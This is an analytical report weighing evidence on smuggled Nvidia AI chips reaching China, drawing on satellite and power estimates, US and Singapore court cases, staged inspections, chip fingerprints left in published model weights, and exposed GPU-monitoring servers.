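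Thermal images from public satellites are much coarser, typically with pixels about 100 metres wide, so a single pixel may cover cooling units, roof and car park together. Evaporative towers also release most of their heat as water vapour, which warms nearby surfaces much less than a dry cooler would. A warm patch over a new building is some evidence that it is in use, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is idle, and neither shows how many chips are inside.

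Night-time images are even less informative about compute. The satellites behind most maps of night lights have pixels around 750 metres wide and record outdoor lighting. Data centres have few windows, and a car park or construction site may be brighter than a building full of working servers. A series of night images could help date the construction of a remote campus, but daytime images do that better.

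### The smallest cluster an image can reveal

Suppose someone claims that a Chinese laboratory is training a model in China on 3,000 smuggled Blackwell chips. The chips would need about 6 MW, at 2.5 H100e each and the Abilene rate of 0.8 kW per H100e. Huawei's machines provide a rough check on that figure. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, which would draw about 580 kW at the Horinger rate. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that this system uses four times as much power as Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwells. The Nvidia rack would therefore draw about 145 kW, and the 42 racks needed for 3,000 chips would also draw about 6 MW. If the operator ran the chips below full power, the total might be nearer 5 MW.

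A small amount of cooling equipment can handle that much heat. One of the Omaha towers has a capacity of about 30 MW, five times what the 3,000 chips need. The building can also be small. A Huawei brochure advertises a prefabricated data centre that fits 1.7 MW of IT equipment into a 974-square-metre building. Three or four of these would be enough, and would together cover about half a football pitch.

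The laboratory wouldn't need a separate building. In Ulanqab, the energy company Envision is building a campus called Galaxy that it plans to expand to 800 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. SemiAnalysis visited a 5 MW hall there, and the 3,000 Blackwells would fill little more than one such hall. Even in a much smaller building, with an estimated 50 MW of IT power, an error by a factor of 1.4 is 20 MW, more than three times the cluster's needs.

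Galaxy also has no conventional central chiller plant, because its liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop. The heat still has to leave the building, but estimates of how much may be wrong if they come from a model based on older equipment. Some of Amazon's standard buildings are even harder to assess because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

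Not finding a new data centre is almost no evidence against a claim about 3,000 chips, because the images would look the same whether or not the claim were true. It would be stronger evidence against a claim that 100,000 Blackwells are on one site, because they would need about 200 MW, more than Horinger's operating buildings use.

Many possible sites lie between these sizes. Epoch AI prioritises the largest data centres and acknowledges that sites below 100 MW may together hold a significant amount of compute. One site of just under 100 MW could run nearly 50,000 Blackwell chips, about as many chips as Megaspeed has unaccounted for. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so a site's absence from it is weak evidence that the site does not exist.

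### Testing a claim against the power supply

Evidence about a data centre's power supply is more useful for refuting claims than for confirming them. A data centre without enough power can't be running all the alleged chips, but spare power doesn't show that the chips are there.

Analysts could test the plans for western China by checking satellite imagery for cooling equipment. The Xinjiang compound was to receive roughly 80,000 of the planned H100s and H200s, which at 1.2 kW each would need nearly 100 MW. Cooling on that scale should be visible. If the compound has far less cooling than that, the chips aren't running there. If it has enough, the chips could still be Huawei's.

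US officials applied the same reasoning to OBON, the Bangkok company that bought the servers in the Super Micro case, ostensibly for AI infrastructure in Thailand. According to Engadget, they said Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 MW of data-centre space the servers needed. That figure is reasonable, since Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, implies around 130 MW, at about 2 kW for each B200 and 1.2 kW for each other chip.

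That is a large amount for Thailand. Mondaq's *Thailand Data Center Entry Kit* puts the country's working data-centre capacity at about 350 MW in 2024. Bangkok's carrier-neutral colocation sites, which rent space to many customers, had about 105 MW between them, so OBON would have needed all of it. But in May 2024 the company said it would put Nvidia servers in a small data centre in Bangkok, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026).

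Nvidia rejected the criticism. "A startup's growth plan in a friendly nation is an opportunity for America," a spokesperson told reporters. The company argued that a startup can borrow against its servers, which helps it obtain capital and data-centre space.

Nvidia's explanation is somewhat plausible. In 2025 Thailand's investment board approved at least 38 data-centre projects with about 2,066 MW of planned capacity, so a company that hoped to find 100 MW within a few years wasn't obviously lying. Lenders also accept servers as collateral, as the Shanghai filings show. But chips lose value quickly in a warehouse, so an honest buyer would have a strong reason to secure power before taking delivery of $2.5 billion worth of servers. Nvidia's explanation became less plausible the longer the servers went without a place to run.

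Nvidia's reply also addresses only whether the company should have been suspicious, which matters for the legal test of "reason to know". Nvidia didn't claim that the servers were running in Thailand. The shortage of power is strong evidence that most of them weren't, though it can't rule out that they were unplugged in a warehouse there.

It also cannot show where the servers went. US officials came to suspect that some had reached Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Alibaba told The Star that it has no business relationship with Super Micro or OBON and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Measuring power in China would do little to test that denial, because 130 MW is more than a third of Thailand's 2024 capacity but only about half a per cent of China's.

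## Criminal cases, interceptions and inspections

The shortage of power in Bangkok suggests that most of OBON's servers never ran in Thailand, but it doesn't show who moved them. Prosecutors can often find out, because they can demand private messages, bank records and shipping files, and can offer a suspect a lighter sentence for cooperating. Court cases are therefore among the best evidence on smuggled chips. But prosecutors are trying to convict people rather than count chips, and the dollar figures they announce often include hardware that never reached China.

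### What each legal stage establishes

A US smuggling case can pass through four stages:

| Stage | Who has to be convinced | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A judge, on an agent's sworn statement | Probable cause for an arrest |
| Indictment | A grand jury, which hears only the prosecution | Probable cause for a trial |
| Guilty plea | A judge, who checks that the facts support the plea | The facts that the defendant admits |
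| Guilty verdict | A trial jury, unanimously | Every element of the crime, beyond reasonable doubt |

The US Department of Justice press release *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* includes the usual warning that a complaint is an accusation and not evidence. That rule is right for a courtroom, but a forecaster can still give a charge some weight, because federal prosecutors seldom charge people without documents or witnesses, and most federal defendants plead guilty.

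Prosecutors in the main chip cases have mostly charged conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit a crime, so they don't have to prove that any servers arrived or how many did. Once they can prove the agreement and a few shipments, they have little reason to trace the rest. Their figure may therefore understate what arrived. It may also overstate it, because it can include attempts, unpaid orders and goods that agents intercepted.

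An acquittal wouldn't show that the chips were never smuggled. Jurors might accept that someone smuggled them and doubt only that the defendant knew about it.

Prosecutors also see only part of the trade. The Commerce and Justice departments count 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to the Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Epoch AI notes that Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces in 2024.

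### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had executives at OBON, which prosecutors call "Company-1", order servers in OBON's name. Prosecutors allege that Super Micro sent the servers through its facilities in Taiwan to OBON and that a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China.

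OBON bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give a specific figure for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China. But Epoch AI also quotes a line from the indictment alleging that "most" of the servers OBON ordered at the defendants' direction ended up there. Scaling Epoch AI's conversion of the full $2.5 billion gives three possible sizes for the same case:

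| Reading | Value of servers in China | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dated shipments | $510 million | 29,000 |
| Half, the least that "most" allows | $1.25 billion | 70,000 |
| Everything OBON bought | $2.5 billion | 141,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation uses the range from the second row to the third, which is a reasonable reading of the indictment. The dummy servers give it some support. Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of these replicas, while $510 million would buy only about 2,000 real eight-chip servers at Epoch AI's average price. A dummy is needed only for a server that has already left the warehouse. However, "thousands" could mean 2,000, so the dummies don't rule out the first row.

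Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the original charges. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed but much weaker evidence of its size, because he could admit to a conspiracy without agreeing on how many servers reached China.

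The other two defendants have not been convicted. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, which also gives Sun's sentencing date as 8 September 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant, and said in August that an independent review had found its current senior managers didn't know about the alleged scheme. If prosecutors present shipping records at Liaw's trial, outsiders may be able to replace "most" with a number.

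### Operation Gatekeeper and Hao Global

The Texas investigation called Operation Gatekeeper is smaller, but its figures are better documented. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The headline figure is $160 million of H100s and H200s, and four other figures are all close to $50 million:

| Amount | What it measures |
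|---|---|
| $160 million | Chips that Hsu and Hao Global bought or tried to buy |
| $53 million | What they paid the supplier |
| Over $50 million | Money they received from China |
| About $50 million | Chips that prosecutors estimate reached China |
| Over $50 million | Chips that agents intercepted in the whole operation |

Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth of chips got through, according to Covering Katy, a local Texas news site that took the figure from the court case. Subtracting the intercepted chips from the $160 million headline figure would give $110 million, more than double that estimate, because most of the $160 million was for chips that Hao Global never paid for. If Hao Global paid for $53 million worth, of which about $50 million worth arrived, the intercepted chips probably came mostly from other people in the network.

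The Wire China reported that, according to his plea agreement, Hsu initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 GPUs from the computer maker Lenovo. Epoch AI uses 1,776, the number that the plea deal indicates reached China, or about a quarter of the order. Lenovo called the order a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court documents indicates that the company took part in the smuggling.

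The cases against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, began later. The complaint against Gong alleges that his workers took Nvidia labels off GPUs in US warehouses and replaced them with labels bearing the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". When the US Department of Justice updated its release in January 2026, both men were in custody awaiting further proceedings, and Hsu was due for sentencing on 18 February.

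Epoch AI leaves known failed smuggling attempts out of its database because intercepted chips add nothing to China's compute. Smuggling can still look more successful than it was if a reporter adds the value of a large interception to the value of the chips that arrived.

### Charges in Singapore

Singapore doesn't enforce US export controls, so its prosecutors charge people with lying to suppliers. In July 2026 the Singapore Police Force (2026) announced further charges in a case that began in February 2025. One defendant, Li, allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that a company named Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers it was buying and lease them to other companies.

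A conviction would prove that Li deceived Super Micro about the servers, but not where they went. They travelled from Singapore to Malaysia, and Singapore's home affairs minister has said that their final destination is unclear, Taipei Times reported. Epoch AI's table nevertheless lists Li Ming as a diversion case involving about 5,600 H100s. Its simulation allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, but anyone who copies the table without that adjustment will treat a charge about a false statement as proof that the chips reached China.

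### The Megaspeed gap

The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024. US authorities are still investigating and have announced no charges against the company. Singapore questioned its former chief executive, Alice Huang, over suspected false declarations about server purchases and found too little evidence to charge her.

The public case rests on a difference of 50,000 between the number of GPUs imported, at least 136,000, and the number Nvidia catalogued, about 86,000. According to Thairath Online, the import figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data covering the period from Megaspeed's founding in 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia's figure comes from its visits to data centres. The subtraction is valid only if both counts cover the same chips at the same date, and they might not for several reasons.

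Timing may explain part of the gap between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the number Nvidia's visitors saw. Malaysian records show that the company imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). If these arrived after Nvidia's visits, they explain about a third of the gap. Timing can't easily explain the rest. According to Crypto News Navigator, a weak source that appears to summarise Bloomberg's reporting, most of the company's Blackwells had arrived more than six months earlier, but Nvidia's visitors saw only a few thousand.

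The chips could also have been in storage. Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but it didn't say how many chips it had found. Some servers may be in data centres that Nvidia hasn't visited, or with lawful buyers. A server that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could also be counted twice, because it could appear in both countries' import records.

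Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that the press reports rest on no verifiable evidence, and it has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor*. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported that the company has also announced an audit of its inventory. The audit would be much stronger evidence than the denial if independent auditors counted the inventory and gave the serial numbers to Nvidia and its server makers.

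Other evidence makes the innocent explanations harder to accept. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Bloomberg found that Nvidia's count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed was 50,000 short. These may or may not be the same 50,000 chips that are missing. If they are, Nvidia was checking the sites against a sales list that left out the missing chips, and could have found every chip on the list without noticing the gap.

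Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that Megaspeed had resisted some of Nvidia's checks. He said the company seemed unwilling to let Nvidia inspect "all the boxes", according to Outlook India's *‘Our Chips Are Being Smuggled’*. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on an internal no-sale list. According to Stanciuc, Teter gave a White House official a different reason in about August 2026, citing bad publicity around Alice Huang. Resistance to inspection is a better reason for suspicion than Megaspeed's ownership structure or rapid growth, although an honest company with secretive tenants might also restrict access.

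Nvidia's no-sale list dates from June 2025, five months before Megaspeed imported the 17,544 GB300s. Nvidia says that the Commerce Department has since let it send Megaspeed parts and replacements, but $787 million of chips, at about $45,000 each, seems like too much for that purpose. The chips may have come from another supplier, since Epoch AI's sources indicate that Megaspeed also bought from Aivres. Either way, Nvidia's ban evidently didn't cut off Megaspeed's supply.

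The Shanghai loan filings make it very likely that companies linked to Alice Huang had restricted hardware in China. But even if each of the 764 machines that Reuters counted held eight chips, the total would be only about 6,100, an eighth of the gap. The Dell servers that reporters traced to a buyer had gone to Aperia, not Megaspeed. Diversion is a more likely explanation for part of the gap than it was a year ago, but nobody outside the investigation can say how large that part is.

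### Who inspects, and what a pass is worth

Chipmakers, server makers and governments all inspect customers' hardware. Nvidia does what it calls post-shipment verifications, and Super Micro audited OBON's servers in August 2025. BIS sends its own agents to do "end-use checks", which test whether the buyer named in the paperwork has the goods and is using them for the stated purpose. BIS needs the host country's cooperation for these checks, and it checked Megaspeed together with Singaporean law enforcement.

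Smugglers also organise inspections. Prosecutors have charged Yuan, alleging that he helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled GPUs on behalf of a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to tell them not to say that the goods were going to China.

Inspectors may not be looking for diversion. In a 2024 case, a broker calling himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI includes the order's 2,400 chips in its list of diverted hardware.

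In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a warehouse with non-working copies of servers they had already sent to China, in preparation for the August 2025 audit, and later reused some of the copies for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker moving serial-number stickers onto the copies and repacking them in Super Micro boxes. According to the indictment, Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer during an inspection in December 2025. The Justice Department calls the staging an "attempt to pass" the government's inspection, which leaves open whether it worked.

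Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a buyer is diverting servers, and the buyer then passes an inspection. If 95% of honest buyers and 10% of diverting buyers pass, the probability of diversion falls to about 4%. Now suppose that half of diverting buyers stage dummy servers and 80% of those pass, while the rest still pass 10% of the time. The overall pass rate for diverting buyers rises to 45%, and passing lowers the probability of diversion only to about 17%. These percentages are invented, but they show that the possibility of dummies can make a passed inspection much weaker evidence.

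An inspection can be made more reliable without checking more boxes. If 30% of the boxes in a warehouse contain dummies, and the inspector picks 20 at random, opens them and turns on the machines, the chance of finding no dummy is 0.7 to the power of 20, or less than one in a thousand. If the buyer chooses the 20 boxes, the chance could be 100%. An inspector who reads stickers without starting the machines can also miss the dummies, however many boxes are checked. Resistance to opening "all the boxes" is so damaging because an honest buyer can satisfy an inspector by opening a few, as long as the inspector chooses them.

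Even a good inspection covers only one place on one day. The buyer can move the same servers between sites undetected unless inspectors visit all the sites at about the same time or record serial numbers to compare later.

### "No evidence of any AI chip diversion"

On 17 May 2025, at a computer trade show in Taipei, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. His company wanted fewer restrictions on its exports.

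Huang's claim that there was "no evidence" was wrong, given what was already public. In 2024, three American news organisations had found restricted Nvidia chips on sale in China, and Reuters had found them in Chinese tenders. Bloomberg had traced servers with H100s to Russia that October. Singapore had charged three men in February 2025, although its minister told reporters the next month only that the servers in that case had gone to Malaysia, according to a Ministry of Home Affairs transcript. None of this was proof in a criminal court. Huang had a much better case if he meant that no US court had convicted anyone of smuggling AI chips to China, but that is a far weaker claim than the one he made.

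Later cases cast further doubt on Huang's statement. Hsu's smuggling ran from October 2024 to May 2025, and the $510 million of Super Micro servers allegedly went to China in roughly the three weeks before Huang spoke. Also in May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed.

Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying, partly because The New York Times had already put chip smuggling on its front page (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). It is easier to show that his statement was false than that he knew it was. Nvidia sells through server makers and cloud companies, and Huang told the Senate that diversion happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", so he may have had no evidence of his own. But because Nvidia sees so little of where its chips end up,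 its not having seen diversion is weak evidence that none occurred.

In November 2025 he made a claim that is easier to test: that Nvidia had repeatedly sampled data centres around the world and found no diversion. Finding nothing is evidence in proportion to how likely the search was to find something. If a search never raises false alarms, the likelihood ratio is simple:

likelihood ratio of finding nothing = 1 − chance that the search would have found diversion if it existed

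Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that smugglers are diverting Nvidia chips on a large scale, and a search then finds nothing. If the search had a 95% chance of detecting the smuggling, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 and the probability falls to 31%. If it had a 20% chance, the ratio is 0.8 and the probability falls only to 88%.

Nvidia's sampling was probably closer to the weaker search. Smuggled chips are not in the data centres that inspectors visit, so an inspector can detect diversion only by knowing how many chips should be there and noticing that some are missing. At Megaspeed, Nvidia's own sales count was 50,000 short. Huang's claim on 29 October 2026 that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" has the same weakness, because a count of deployed chips would not include any on their way to Shanghai.

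Five weeks later Huang told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He also said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). That would count in Megaspeed's favour if Nvidia had chosen which boxes to open and matched every serial number to a machine that was switched on, but by Huang's own account it never got to look in all the boxes.

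## Traces left in models, networks and firmware

Someone who can't get into a data centre can sometimes examine the models it produced. Many Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, showed that these files can preserve a mark of the chip on which a model started. The group published his findings as *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

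### How a chip marks a model

Before training, software gives every weight a starting value that looks random. A generator computes these values from one number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, has a generator called Philox, according to the Russian report *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026).

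A GPU splits this work among many threads, small workers that run side by side. Each thread has its own numbers and takes its turn to fill a position, so the number of threads decides where each value lands. Suppose an invented seed gives worker A the numbers 0.3, −1.1 and 0.8, and gives other numbers to workers B, C and D. The first eight weights depend on how many workers share the job:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
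|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three workers | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.4 | −1.1 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Four workers | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 | −1.1 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Worker A fills positions 1, 4 and 7 if there are three workers, and positions 1, 5 and 9 if there are four. If training has changed every weight except those at positions 5 and 6, these two can still show how many workers there were. Values of −1.1 and 0.9 mean there were four, while 0.9 and −0.2 mean there were three. Positions 1 to 3 can't distinguish the two layouts, because both put the same values there.

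The number of threads on a chip depends on its number of processing units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. For large blocks of weights, each unit runs 2,048 threads, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

| Chips | Processing units | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (the server version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
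| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Chips in the same row leave the same mark, so the method can't distinguish an H100 from an H800, which Nvidia could once legally sell to China.

Training overwrites most of a model's starting values, but not all. Some rows of weights are for symbols that may never appear in the training text, and some of those rows keep their original values. Other weights keep only a statistical resemblance to the originals. Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *SeedPrints*, independently of DePue, that the seed leaves biases in a model's predictions that remain detectable throughout training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Both papers study the seed rather than the chip, so they support only the claim that traces of the starting values survive training.

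DePue didn't know the seed or the layout, so he searched for them. For each combination of the two, a program calculated what the surviving weights should have been and measured how closely the published ones matched.

### Results

DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, enough that some wrong ones will match fairly well by luck. He expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands above random variation. That is reasonable, since a one-in-6-trillion fluke corresponds to about 7.3 sigma. The strongest results for the six models he linked to Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, which rules out luck.

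| Developer | Earlier model matching Hopper | Newer models matching Blackwell | Chip group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) | B200/B300 |
| | | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | GB200/GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026), Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | GB200/GB300 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | B200/B300 |
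| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | GB200/GB300 |

Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that DePue also tried to recreate the starting values by running unmodified PyTorch on an H100 and a B300. The B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. Another 16 rows were highly correlated with the published ones, and training had partly altered the remaining eight. The H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values of the older DeepSeek-V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows, and changing the seed by one eliminated the match. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows of Kimi K3 that DePue tested.

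The search also found the same seed for both DeepSeek models. A laboratory that reuses its code could easily reuse its seed, but a faulty search would be very unlikely to return the same number twice. This is another reason to trust the result, besides the sigma figures.

DePue then checked the method against 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its results matched every disclosure. A method that was wrong one time in ten would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time, so the test doesn't establish near-perfect accuracy. It is also weaker evidence for the Blackwell readings if most of the 24 models were trained on Hopper chips. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra is one clear Blackwell case. It matched the 152-unit layout, and Nvidia stated in its technical report that it used the GB200 in one phase of the model's training.

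Not every Chinese developer's models show the change. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on other specialised chips, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in it. If the method were biased toward Blackwell, these models should have matched Blackwell too.

### What a match leaves open

The fingerprint shows which kind of chip created the starting values. Developers usually create these values on the machines that will do the training, so a Blackwell fingerprint suggests training on Blackwell. But a laboratory could create the values on a few Blackwells and move the job to other hardware. A model can also inherit its fingerprint from an earlier model. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be the same model with more training at the end, so the six models may represent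 only five large training runs. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, consists mostly of Hopper-era weights but has a small part that matches the B200 or B300.

AMD's MI300X can produce the same layouts as Nvidia's Blackwell. It has 304 processing units, and it reproduced the Blackwell arrangements when DePue left only 148 or 152 of them active. He ruled out AMD hardware for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by checking values that Nvidia and AMD chips round differently. Of the 377 surviving values on which the two companies' chips disagree, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD.

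For the other five models, DePue considers AMD very unlikely, because every chip in the cluster would need the same odd setting. The argument works well for MiniMax-M3, which matches 148 units. It is a little weaker for the four models that match 152, because 152 is half of 304 and an operator might have a reason to split each chip into two equal parts. Even if the chips were AMD's, the laboratories would still have used restricted hardware, because the US also restricts exports of the MI300X to China.

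For a claim about hidden compute, where a chip ran matters much more than which chip it was. An Nvidia Blackwell chip in Johor, Malaysia, would leave the same marks as one in Shanghai, so the fingerprint can't help distinguish renting from smuggling (the likelihood ratio is 1). Plenty of chips were available to rent. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025.

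In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand. DePue's reading of Kimi K3 fits both parts of that allegation. It also adds weight to them because DePue relied independently on a public file, while Kratsios relied on US intelligence. But it supports only the claim about the chip type, and both men leave open where Moonshot trained the model.

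A match with the GB200 and GB300 group makes renting slightly more likely, because those chips usually come in 72-chip racks, which are harder to smuggle than ordinary servers. But the loan filing for a GB300 rack in Shanghai suggests that at least one has reached China.

Because of the November 2026 rule, a Blackwell match in a model started in 2027 will be better evidence of a violation than any of the six matches so far. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the rule covers large-scale renting by Chinese companies and requires licences for chips bound for Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

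### How many chips

Unemployment Labs also estimated the size of the training runs:

number of chips = 6 × active parameters × training tokens ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × length of run)

Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for any one token. DePue assumed that the chips achieve 35% of their rated speed and that most of the models' runs lasted two to three months. His best estimates range from 500–600 chips for MiniMax-M3 to 2,000–3,000 for Kimi K3. His estimates for the five large runs add up to 6,600–9,250 chips.

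These figures are much weaker evidence than the fingerprints. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranges from 250 to 4,500 chips, and DePue's estimates would double if the chips achieved half the assumed utilisation. The formula gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, which is encouragingly close to the 2,048 DeepSeek disclosed, but this checks only one model. The Russian report gave about 12,000 chips for the five runs and 4,500 for Kimi K3, well above the current table, so DePue has apparently lowered his estimates. The researchers are not confident in the numbers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026).

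At 2.5 H100e per chip, roughly 9,250 Blackwells come to about 23,000 H100e, or 3.5% of Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100e of smuggled compute. Learning whether the fingerprints came from rented or smuggled chips would therefore do little to confirm or undermine that estimate. Each run is also about the size of cluster that satellite images can't reveal.

### Who has checked the result

DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently verified his findings, but he hasn't named them. He used to work at one of these companies, and both compete with the Chinese laboratories, so a sceptic could reasonably want someone else to check. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report, cites a 14 November analysis that found the public code repository covered only five sets of weights, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi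 K3.1-Pro missing. At that time no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

Checking the result would not be expensive. The model files are public, so a doubter could rent a B300, run PyTorch with the recovered seed and compare the rows. Little other evidence on hidden compute is so easy to check. DePue must have known that a false result would soon embarrass him, so deliberate fabrication is unlikely. An honest mistake is also hard to reconcile with 445 exactly matching rows, because a wrong seed or layout would produce none.

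### Leaving no trace

A developer can easily avoid the method, most simply by not publishing the weights. A developer who does publish them can create the starting values on a CPU instead of a GPU, use software that gives the same values on every chip, or delete or overwrite the unused rows before release.

A laboratory could leave a misleading trace by creating the values on an old H100 and then training on Blackwells, which would make the model match Hopper. A Blackwell match is more trustworthy than a Hopper match because it would attract American investigators, so nobody has an obvious reason to fake one. The Hopper matches for Alibaba and the others are therefore only modest evidence that these companies didn't use Blackwells.

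Missing traces are already a problem, since DePue recovered no signature from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the weights don't show why. DeepSeek may have trained it on different hardware, changed its software or cleaned the file. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (February 2026) reported that a US official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips before releasing its next model. If DeepSeek tried to do this with V4-Flash, it missed hundreds of rows.

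Laboratories have known since 12 November which fingerprints to remove, so the lack of a Blackwell fingerprint in a model released in 2027 will be almost no evidence that it was trained on other chips. Matches in models released before 12 November keep their value as evidence.

### Servers that answer strangers

Lava, an Israeli security firm, found another kind of trace on the open internet. Many data centres run DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia tool that reports each GPU's temperature, workload, memory use, exact chip model and unique ID. It is meant for internal use, but some operators leave it open, with no password, to anyone who knows the address. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026), four scans between March and May 2026 found more than 12,000 GPUs on just over 2,000 exposed servers worldwide.

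In October Lava reported finding 4,724 Nvidia GPUs, including 32 B300s, at addresses located in China. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that 374 of the GPUs were of the Blackwell generation, across four models. Those 374 may include gaming cards, because Nvidia also uses the Blackwell design in cards such as the RTX 5090, which Lava found in its worldwide sample. About 86% of the 374 were in groups of eight, as in a typical AI server, but people also build eight-card machines from gaming cards. The 32 B300s are not gaming cards, and would fill four servers at eight chips each.

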